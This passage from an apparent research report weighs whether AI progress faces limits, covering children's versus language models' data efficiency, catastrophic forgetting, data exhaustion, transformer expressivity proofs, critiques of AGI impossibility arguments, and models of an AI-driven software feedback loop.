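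The models do much worse on some rules that children master. They barely beat guessing when judging how to turn a statement into a question. On the rules for which noun a pronoun can refer to, models level off at about 75 percent even with 100 million words, while children reach 90 percent by age six, according to *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026). Most of the models also have an advantage over children because they go through their training text three to ten times.

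Facts about the world are even harder to learn from so little text. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts of what children in 20 families heard, recorded by cameras the children wore. Trained on all 2.8 million tokens, one model scored 67 percent on a grammar test but 50 percent, the same as guessing, on a test of everyday physical and social knowledge.

Children also become better at learning words as they grow. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) fitted a formula to vocabulary records from 1,841 children. In the formula, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to some power. If every hearing of a word counted equally,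 the power would be 1, and the odds would double when a child's age doubled. The fitted powers were between 10.6 and 13.3, so doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by at least 1,500. Frank then trained language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and the models' powers stayed close to 1.

The children's learning may accelerate partly because their memory and processing speed improve as they grow. The records also rely on parents' reports of which words a child says, so they partly measure speaking skill. But Frank suggests that children also use the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones, which the small models seem to do much less.

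*A Unified Assessment* offers two explanations for the remaining difference between children and models. A child's input may contain structure that current models can't use, or people may rely on something besides the kind of statistical learning that models do. The BabyLM results aren't enough to choose between these explanations because they come mostly from small models trained on modest budgets. They show what researchers have achieved with 100 million words, but not the most a machine could learn from that many.

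### How each adjusts its connections

Artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each parameter contributed to an error. In a chain of two units, for example, the first might multiply an input of 2 by a weight of 3 and pass on 6. The second multiplies 6 by a weight of 0.5 and outputs 3. The correct answer is 5, so the output has to rise. Adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the output by 0.6. Adding 0.1 to the first weight raises the first unit's output by 0.2, which the second unit halves, so the final output rises by only 0.1. Backpropagation starts from the error and works backwards through the layers, calculating these effects for every parameter in one pass.

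The program needs the value of the second weight to calculate the effect of the first. A synapse has no obvious access to the strengths of synapses further along the path. Synapses seem to change mainly in response to nearby signals, such as the activity of the two neurons they join and chemicals like dopamine.

Lillicrap and colleagues proposed in *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020) that brains might still achieve something similar. Many nerve fibres run from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. Signals along these fibres could push the earlier neurons towards activity that would have given a better result. Each synapse could then learn from the difference between its neuron's activity before and after the push, using only local information. Nobody has shown that the brain learns this way.

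Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the paper, later suggested that backpropagation might be better than whatever the brain does. He told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that large language models know hundreds of times more than any one person, even though they have far fewer connections. The comparison still holds for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has about a sixtieth as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

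Brains learn from far less data per connection than language models do. A 13-year-old has about a million synapses for every word heard so far, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 15 words of training text for every parameter. One would expect evolution to favour a method that learns a lot from each experience, even if it needs many connections. Developers have plenty of text but pay for every parameter, so they want a method that stores a lot of knowledge in few connections. Hinton may therefore be right that backpropagation stores more knowledge per connection, even though brains learn more from each example. But the evidence about knowledge per connection is weak, because Zheng and Meister estimate that people never come close to filling the storage they have.

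### Why finished models mostly stop learning

If a developer trains a finished model on new material alone, the model can quickly get worse at what it knew before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same parameters serve many purposes. Training on Finnish law changes them to reduce errors on Finnish law, and nothing in the procedure protects the model's knowledge of French cooking. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma, that a model has to be flexible enough to learn new things and stable enough to keep old ones.

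A developer can reduce forgetting by mixing old material with the new, but must then train on the old material again. Add-ons such as low-rank adaptation avoid this retraining, but require a way to choose the right one for each task. Safety is another reason to keep parameters fixed, since companies would have to keep testing a model after release if it changed with every conversation. Companies therefore update their models centrally every few weeks or months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026).

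A model whose parameters are fixed can still learn temporarily. For example, it can follow the rules of an invented game described in the conversation.

Recent work suggests that the problem can be solved. *TFGN* (2026) describes a method that let an 8-billion-parameter model learn from three successive batches of new text, each of about a billion tokens, with almost no forgetting and without rereading old material. Each batch was still tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in a full training run. In December 2026, Benchmark.pl's *AI potrafi poprawić samą siebie. To może zmienić przyszłość sztucznej inteligencji* reported on an open language model that analyses its own mistakes and modifies its own parameters. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton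 and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build systems that learn continually from their own experience, so they have a commercial interest in being right.

### When the text runs out

Villalobos and colleagues, writing for Epoch AI, estimate that public text good enough for training amounts to about 300 trillion tokens after allowing for repeated use, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set is about a tenth of the central estimate, though companies that keep their training sets secret may have used more.

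In 2022, they had predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They revised this for two reasons. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as useful as books and scientific papers, which made the supply about five times larger. Other researchers also found that a model can be trained on the same text several times without much harm, which increased the effective supply by another factor of two to five.

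If developers increased parameters and text in the proportions Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The run that Epoch AI considered feasible for 2030 is four times larger, but its developer could put the extra computation into a bigger model. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that bigger models could provide the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in computation before the gains level off.

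That calculation may be too optimistic because it relies on Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, which treats the error from too few parameters and the error from too little text as separate. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the law fits poorly when models reread a small amount of text, because a shortage of text hurts big models more than small ones.

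Developers can also get more out of the text they have. Kim and colleagues gave models only 200 million tokens but as much computation as they could use. With standard methods, the models eventually overfitted, memorising details of the training text and getting worse at predicting new text. The researchers countered this by shrinking the parameters slightly at every training step, though up to 30 times more strongly than usual, and by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. When they gave an existing model extra training in mathematics, their approach got better results with 4 billion tokens than the usual one did with 73 billion.

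Xu and colleagues also hid random words from the model during part of its training, which helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text. Both teams used small models, so the gains may not carry over to training sets of trillions of tokens. The gains are also small compared with the 240,000-fold difference between children and machines, which would take between seven and eight successive fivefold gains to close.

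### Data that machines produce

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a public list of such projects, lists a training set of 17 trillion tokens, more than 8 trillion of them synthetic. It also lists Monad, a small model that the company Pleias trained entirely on synthetic text based on 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

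A model that rewrites an encyclopedia article can help another model learn the facts in it by explaining them in many ways, turning them into questions and answers, or spelling out steps that the original skipped. It cannot add facts that neither it nor the article contains. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any model or simulation of it, so a system has to keep learning from the world itself. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects data for the largest training runs to be hard to find, but concludes that synthetic data, together with images, video and sound, should be enough.

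Reinforcement learning can produce useful data without relying on another model's judgement if a program can check the answers. The developer has a model attempt a mathematics problem many times and rewards the attempts that reach the right result. As Patel's believer explained in 2023, this becomes practical once a model is good enough to succeed occasionally. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, training can make the reasoning in that attempt more likely. The success rate might then rise to ten in a hundred and later to ninety, and the developer can move on to harder problems. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train specialists in different fields and then combined their skills in a single model.

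The sceptic in the debate replied that reinforcement learning only brought out abilities a model already had. The distinction between bringing out abilities and adding new ones has become less important in practice. By 2026, some of the downloadable models that Yang and Armour tested scored above 80 percent on AIME problems, whose answers a program can easily check.

The method takes a lot of computing power, because an attempt thousands of tokens long may reveal only whether the answer was right. It is also hard to apply where results take years to appear or people disagree about what counts as success, as in diplomacy. For mathematics and programming, though, the supply of training data depends mostly on computing power and good problems, and much less on how much people have written.

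### Two readings of human learning

Patel's sceptic takes the amount of data machines need as a sign that they don't really generalise. GPT-4 was trained on text that would take a person 20,000 years to read, yet models of its time could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. A child who learns that the Sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, while a network has to be trained on the idea many times in different contexts. More text will not help if the method is wrong. Frank's finding that learning accelerates in children but not in small language models fits this reading.

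Others argue that because a child's brain learns a language from fewer than 100 million words, much better learning is physically possible, and engineers may find out how to achieve it. Forethought adds that the brain is not the best possible learner, since people spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and uses this to estimate how far AI software could improve. Patel's believer also thinks the comparison with children makes machines look worse than they are, because much of their training text is junk, such as shopping pages, and predicting the next word is a poor way to teach useful work.

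Both readings could be correct, because machines may lack something important that engineers will later supply. At the end of 2023, Patel gave a 70 percent chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30 percent chance that the sceptic was right.

How much a model's inefficient learning matters depends on the task. Where text is plentiful or a program can check the answers, a developer can pay for one inefficient training run and copy the result. Efficiency matters more where experience is scarce, as with a new laboratory technique or an opponent who keeps changing tactics. A current model can handle some of these cases by reading a description of the situation before it acts, but it cannot build up years of experience as a human specialist does unless its developer retrains it or it keeps good notes.

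## Whether present architectures have a built-in ceiling

A developer can make up for inefficient learning with more data and computation, but only if the network can learn the task at all. Some critics argue that today's networks could never do certain things at any size. Dettmers argues instead that their design is already so good that researchers can hardly improve it.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets each token collect information from the tokens before it, and a second step processes the numbers that represent each token separately. A model with 100 layers does this 100 times for every token it writes, however hard the question is.

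### What a transformer can work out in one pass

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 4. The ball moves to position 3 and then to 4, stays there during the third swap, and returns to 1 in the fourth. A transformer that has to name the final position straight away must process the whole list of swaps in one pass through its layers. It can handle four swaps, but the list can be any length, while the number of layers is fixed.

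*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) reviews proofs that a transformer answering immediately cannot solve problems of this kind at every input length. The proofs rely on unproven assumptions that most computer scientists believe.

The limit can be very high, because a network does not have to follow the swaps one by one. It can combine them in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which reduces a thousand swaps to a single rearrangement in about ten rounds. In principle, a network with 100 layers could handle an enormously long list. Trained networks do worse. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers, most with four layers, to work out the result of a long series of rearrangements. The hardest version had 60 possible results. Models that had to answer immediately did well on short lists, and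 models with more layers coped with longer ones, but once the lists were long enough, every model did no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60.

Models that learned to write down the arrangement after every step solved lists of every length tested, up to 128. In the cup example, such a model would write 3, 4, 4, 1. Each step requires only the previous position and the next swap, so the model can easily do it in one pass. Because the model reads its own output before writing the next token, it goes through all its layers again at every step.

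When the researchers erased these written steps just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. They also erased the reasoning of downloadable models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing everything. The experiment shows that these models depend on their written reasoning, but not that every model would have to, because nobody knows how well a model could do on these mathematics problems in a single pass.

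Merrill and Sabharwal found that the amount a transformer gains from writing intermediate steps depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input.

| Steps written | Steps if n is 1,000 | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that a fixed number of layers can solve |
| About log n | 10 | Hardly anything more |
| About n | 1,000 | Follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as the ball under the cups |
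| About n² | 1,000,000 | Also tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

The last row covers almost everything people normally use computers for. The results describe what a transformer could do with the right parameters, but training might not find them. The proofs of what transformers can do also assume a simplified form of attention and a small change to the standard design.

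Written steps take time as well. At Claude Fable 5.1's speed of 62 tokens a second, a million one-token steps would take about four and a half hours and fill the million tokens that Claude Opus 5 can accept. A network cannot avoid this by writing all the steps at once, because He and colleagues prove that no fixed number of passes can produce the reasoning such problems require. The formal results therefore put a ceiling on what a transformer can do in one pass, but for a model that can write as much as it needs, they mainly imply that hard problems take longer.

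### The claim that learning to be human-like is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much broader claim. They say they have proved that nobody can, in practice, create human-like intelligence by training a program on data, even under ideal conditions.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. The examples contain no errors. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and she knows that a suitable program exists. She has to find a program A, no longer than her computer's memory allows, for which

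probability that A's behaviour is human-like ≥ |B(s)| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. The chance that a random behaviour would be human-like is the size of B(s) divided by the size of B. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, the program has to be right slightly more than 1 percent of the time. The margin above chance, ε(n), can shrink as n, the length of the description of the situation, increases, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed on every attempt.

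According to their Ingenia Theorem, this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in time that grows only as a fixed power of n. Like the results about transformers, this depends on a widely believed conjecture. The proof starts from a different problem, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Given example inputs labelled 0 or 1, the task is to tell which of two cases holds: either a short program can predict every label, or no short program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin.

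If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could use it to solve Hirahara's problem. She would train a program on the labelled examples and test it on new ones. If the program did better than chance, the labels would be predictable, and if it failed after enough attempts, they would not be. Since no fast solution to Hirahara's problem exists, no fast learning method exists either.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that resembles a human mind only in undemanding tests. They add that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because putting the pieces together would be intractable too.

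Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that some learning problems are intractable but denies that the proof applies to human behaviour. To solve Hirahara's problem, Dr. Ingenia's method would have to work on almost any data that a computer could generate quickly, including data scrambled by a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable. Human behaviour is far more regular. People's sentences mostly follow grammar, for example, and their chess moves follow the rules. A method could therefore learn from human behaviour and still fail on scrambled data.

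Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out things that computers already do. Replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" changes none of the mathematics, and the proof would then imply that no program can learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a collection of labelled images. Programs have done this since 2012. The proof would apply equally to telling dark images from bright ones.

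A defender might reply that human behaviour includes some unpredictable data, since people can carry out almost any procedure, including encryption. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for complicated procedures, and that a program could learn much more easily if the data included their written working. Without the working, some data would be impossible to predict, such as messages encrypted with a secret random key, but nobody would expect a human-like mind to predict those either.

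Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem because they made many things easier for Dr. Ingenia. But they made one thing much harder by requiring her method to work on data unlike anything people produce. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible. A repaired proof would have to describe human behaviour precisely in mathematical terms and show that no learning method suits it.

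Existing models also do far better than the theorem would suggest if it applied to human writing. The refitted scaling law gives Chinchilla an average error of 1.97, which corresponds to a probability of about 14 percent for the token a human writer used. A random guess among tens of thousands of tokens would be right less than 0.01 percent of the time. Good results at any particular size don't contradict van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, because it concerns what happens as situations become more complex. For the same reason, it doesn't specify how complex a situation has to be before AI fails.

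In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij and Guest warn that AI models are no substitute for understanding human thought. They could be right even if AI becomes extremely capable. A chess program, for example, can beat people while playing very differently from them.

### Whether only living things can improvise

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that general intelligence requires being alive. Their argument is about affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that a thing presents to someone with a goal. A brick can hold a door open, crack a nut or keep a tarpaulin from blowing away. The argument runs roughly as follows:

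1. A general intelligence must be able to find new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the possible uses of a thing in advance.
3. An algorithm can deal only with possibilities that somebody has defined in advance.
4. Therefore no algorithm can be a general intelligence, even if it controls a robot.

Roli and colleagues think this conclusion does not apply to organisms, because organisms are not algorithms. An organism continually builds and repairs itself, so it has needs, and those needs give it goals of its own. They accept that AI could become powerful and have "quite impressive and general abilities", but they think it would still lack this one.

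The third step is the weakest. A program can find a use for a brick without a list of uses, by working out what something heavy, hard and flat could do. Roli and colleagues might object that the program is still choosing from a fixed set of possibilities, since a language model can write only combinations of the tokens in its vocabulary. But those combinations include every sentence anyone could write in English, even descriptions of uses for a brick that nobody has thought of.

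Stiefel and Coggan, who argued that superintelligence would need impossible amounts of energy, reject the claim that only organisms can have agency. They agree that human-level intelligence requires agency and adaptability, but think a machine that followed the same principles as living cells could probably have both without being made of proteins and DNA. They do not answer the argument about affordances in detail, but their position shows that someone can be very sceptical about silicon chips without thinking that intelligence requires life.

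Roli and colleagues also apply their argument to mathematics. Their example is a riddle left in the coffee room of a mathematics department. It looked like an algebra problem, but solving it required seeing the digits as drawings and counting their closed loops (an 8 has two and a 6 has one). They say that mathematicians make discoveries through similar shifts of perspective, and that such an insight "is not algorithmic". Unlike their general argument, this claim is fairly easy to test, because an important new proof produced by a computer program would count against it.

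Jaeger has since put more weight on goals. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that living systems can set their own goals because they make themselves, and that algorithms can do neither. In Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he emphasises that living systems, unlike algorithms, can judge which problems are worth solving. This claim is about where an AI's goals come from, and it sets no limit on how well an AI could pursue a goal a person gave it.

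### Whether researchers can improve on the transformer

Dettmers claims that the transformer is "close to physically optimal". He argues that any system that processes information has to combine nearby pieces of information and bring in information from further away. A transformer does the first with its token-by-token step and the second with attention, and Dettmers thinks it does both in the simplest way available. He expects research on attention to bring smaller and smaller gains. He says state-based models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token, address the same problem and so can't improve much on the transformer.

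He gives no calculation to support this. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient chips could become, but nobody has made a comparable estimate of the least computation needed to reach a given level of skill, so it is hard to say how close the transformer is to that minimum.

Attention is also an obvious place to reduce computation. In its standard form, each token is compared with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons in each layer, and one of a million tokens needs about 500 billion. Most of a long document has little bearing on any particular word, so a design that could pick out the relevant parts might skip most of these comparisons.

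The best evidence against Dettmers would be a new design that matched the transformer's results with, say, a tenth of the computation, using the same data and chips. The test would have to involve large models, because many ideas that help small networks stop helping as the networks grow. A series of smaller improvements that together cut computation tenfold would also count. Years of well-funded research that produced savings of only a few percent would support his view.

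Dettmers himself expects better software to matter a great deal. He warns that the big laboratories' data centres could lose much of their value if software innovations help more than scale, and suggests that smaller companies such as Moonshot AI might use such innovations to build the best model. This is consistent with his claim about the transformer only if the innovations are in something else, such as training methods or data. Children learn from little text, which suggests that training, at least, could improve a lot.

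Even if Dettmers is right about the design, developers could still make transformers more capable with more computation, but they would have to pay the full cost of each improvement.

### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported what looked like direct evidence of a ceiling. They tested models that reason in writing, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 discs and 1,023 for 10.

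The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy dropped to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Telling them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that part of the collapse came from the test itself. Another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river under certain rules, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the study counted the models' answers as failures. The largest Hanoi puzzles also required more text than the models could write. At about ten tokens a move, the solution for 13 discs would take about 82,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they did well.

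The length limit does not explain all the failures, because accuracy had already collapsed at 10 discs, where the moves would have taken only about 10,000 tokens. Small errors could explain much of the rest. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time would complete all 1,023 moves only about once in 29,000 attempts. At 99.9 percent, it would succeed 36 percent of the time. A modest improvement in accuracy per move can therefore turn near-certain failure into frequent success, which would be unexpected if the architecture had a fixed ceiling.

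Later that year, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that they had solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves. They told a small language model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time and used repeated votes to catch mistakes. Apple's researchers had found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, but people could get round it without changing the architecture.

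### Results from late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

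Results on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's very difficult mathematics test, show how quickly AI has improved over a broader range of problems. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

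The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al.) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent.

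These results refute the idea that written reasoning stops working on moderately hard puzzles. They don't contradict the theorems about single passes, because the models could write out their reasoning. But they show that the limits in those theorems don't prevent models from doing some of the hardest mathematics anyone has done.

They are also strong evidence against the claim that mathematical insight is beyond algorithms. Roli and colleagues could point out that Alpöge guided the approach and may have supplied the key insights. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Jaeger's more recent claim is unaffected, because mathematicians had chosen the problem long before Claude existed.

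Van Rooij and colleagues predict that AI's performance "cannot scale up" to situations as complex as those people deal with. The results on freelance projects are a difficulty for this prediction, because the projects are real situations and AI's success rate on them rose sixteenfold in about a year. The results don't affect the Ingenia Theorem, which concerns a different problem. Van Rooij and colleagues could also say that producing work as good as a professional's does not make a system think like one.

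Dettmers wrote in December 2025 that AI progress might be reaching a plateau, and the next year's results are strong evidence against that. They are weaker evidence about whether the transformer is close to optimal. If the new models are transformers, the design was capable of much more than its critics expected, but there might still be no way to make it more efficient. If they use a substantially different design, Dettmers was wrong about how much new designs could add.

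Both mathematical results come from a field where programs can check answers, which suits reinforcement learning. The success rate is much lower on freelance work, where people have to judge the results, though those projects differ from mathematics in many other ways. High scores in mathematics are even weaker evidence of how well AI would do at tasks such as choosing a defence policy, where nobody may know for a decade whether the choice was right.

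None of these results involves physical work either, which Dettmers regards as essential to AGI. He says robots improve with more data much as language models do, but that data about the physical world costs too much to collect. A developer can copy a web page almost for free, whereas practising shirt folding takes a robot, a room, some shirts and real time for every attempt. He adds that many of the jobs robots still cannot do, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts, are not worth automating. Both points are about cost, so they would be weaker if robots became cheaper or learned more from simulations.

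## Whether AI-made improvements can outrun the limits on hardware

The earlier estimates of growth in chips and computing power assume that people do most of the research. If AI did that research, better AI could produce better software and chips, which would make AI better still. A developer short of chips could then get far more out of the ones it had. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would lead to an "intelligence explosion". How far this process could go depends on how much room for improvement remains and how quickly improvements become harder to find.

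### Three feedback loops

Forethought estimates the room for improvement in three loops. It measures the gains in effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better software. If a new program gets the same result with half as many operations, effective compute doubles.

| Feedback loop | Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| AI writes better software | about 12 |
| AI designs better chips | about 2 with present technology, about 6 near the Landauer limit |
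| AI and robots build more chips | about 5 with energy captured on Earth, 9 more with solar power from space |

The gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Software and chip design together come to about 18 orders of magnitude. Chip production raises the total to 23, or to 32 if machines captured all the energy the Sun gives off.

The production figure is a very distant limit. Forethought assumes that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 percent, and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply 3,000-fold. Even if "energy supply" means only electricity, 3,000 times today's supply is about a tenth of all the sunlight that reaches the ground. Solar panels that convert a fifth of the light would have to cover roughly half the planet, including the oceans, to produce that much. Forethought says it sets aside human constraints,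 and it calls the work a rough research note.

Chip factories and power stations take years to build, but a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrates on the software loop.

### How Forethought estimates the room in software

Forethought imagines a future model, which it calls GPT-6, that takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train, while a human lifetime's learning takes about 10²⁴. If the model's computations were as useful as a brain's, it would have needed 100,000 times as much computation as the brain to learn. That suggests training efficiency could improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

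Forethought then adds 4 to 10 because a machine could learn from better material than people do and would not have the biological limits under which brains evolved. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

This second step is the weakest. The human brain shows that something can learn with about as much computation as a brain uses, but nobody has found a general learner that needs less. Forethought's reasons suggest that a more efficient one is possible, but they don't show how much more efficient it could be, and the top of the range is a million times the bottom.

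The first step is uncertain too. OpenAI's real GPT-6 models, released in 2026, almost certainly took far less than 10²⁹ FLOP to train, because the largest training runs of 2025 used about 10²⁶. If a model matched people after 10²⁷ FLOP of training, it would be only 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation could raise or lower that figure by a factor of 100. Even so, a 1,000-fold improvement would let one chip do work that now takes a thousand.

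Software has improved quickly without much help from AI. The computation needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold in seven years, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a reduction of twelve orders of magnitude would take about 30 years.

### Why returns might diminish

Thorstad argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. He disputes Bostrom's suggestion that AI will become easier to improve as it advances. According to *Summary*, an online précis of his paper, Bostrom drew partly on trends that would mean machine intelligence had been doubling every 18 months. Thorstad replies that for fifty years, hardware improvements have brought diminishing gains in intelligence. The scaling laws support his reply, since halving a model's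 reducible error takes about 49 times as much computation.

Research also tends to become harder. Chan and colleagues point out that in computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers.

However, discoveries in those fields did not create new researchers. If AI did all the research, a program twice as efficient would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. That would equal the work of 20 million human researchers. They allow a factor of ten either way and assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models. So even if Thorstad is right that each discovery will be harder than the last, progress could still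 accelerate if the number of AI researchers grew fast enough.

### When the software loop speeds up or fades

Chan and colleagues use a standard formula from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = c × A¹⁻ᵝ × Eᵏ

A is the efficiency of the software, dA/dt is how fast it is improving, E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent k measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. The ratio k/β, usually written r, is how many times software efficiency doubles in the long run when research effort doubles.

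Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software efficiency also doubles research effort. The loop speeds up if that effort produces more than one further doubling (r above 1) and slows down if it produces less than one. In the table, β is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent rate that Chan and colleagues use.

| r | Months taken by each of the first five doublings | Time for a thousandfold gain | Time for 12 orders of magnitude |
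|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5, 5.5, 6.8, 8.4, 10.3 | 11 years | 6,600 years |
| 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 3.8 years | 15 years |
| 1.4 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5 | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

A fading loop can still produce a thousandfold gain in about a decade, but in practice it would never get near Forethought's limit. With r at 1.4, the formula gives a thousandfold gain in a year and a half and the remaining nine orders of magnitude in about five weeks. The five-week figure is not credible. Chan and colleagues warn that the formula breaks down at extreme speeds because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

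Economists estimate r by comparing past growth in the number of researchers with past improvements in software. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) did this for several kinds of software. Ho and Whitfill later did the same for three areas of AI research, in work that Chan and colleagues cite.

| Field | Estimate of r | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | |
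| Computer vision | | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Three areas of AI (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21 |

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, summarizes the earlier work with a value of about 1.25. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only two of the seven intervals exclude values below 1, at which the loop would fade. The central estimate for chess is based on the best data and is the only one below 1, but it is not statistically distinguishable from 1.

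These estimates may be too high for a world with a fixed supply of chips. Computing power grew rapidly while the number of researchers was growing, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra computation. The estimates may also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests. Gaining one point on the index takes roughly 15 percent more effective compute. They take r to be about 1, so the loop can sustain itself only if each added point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

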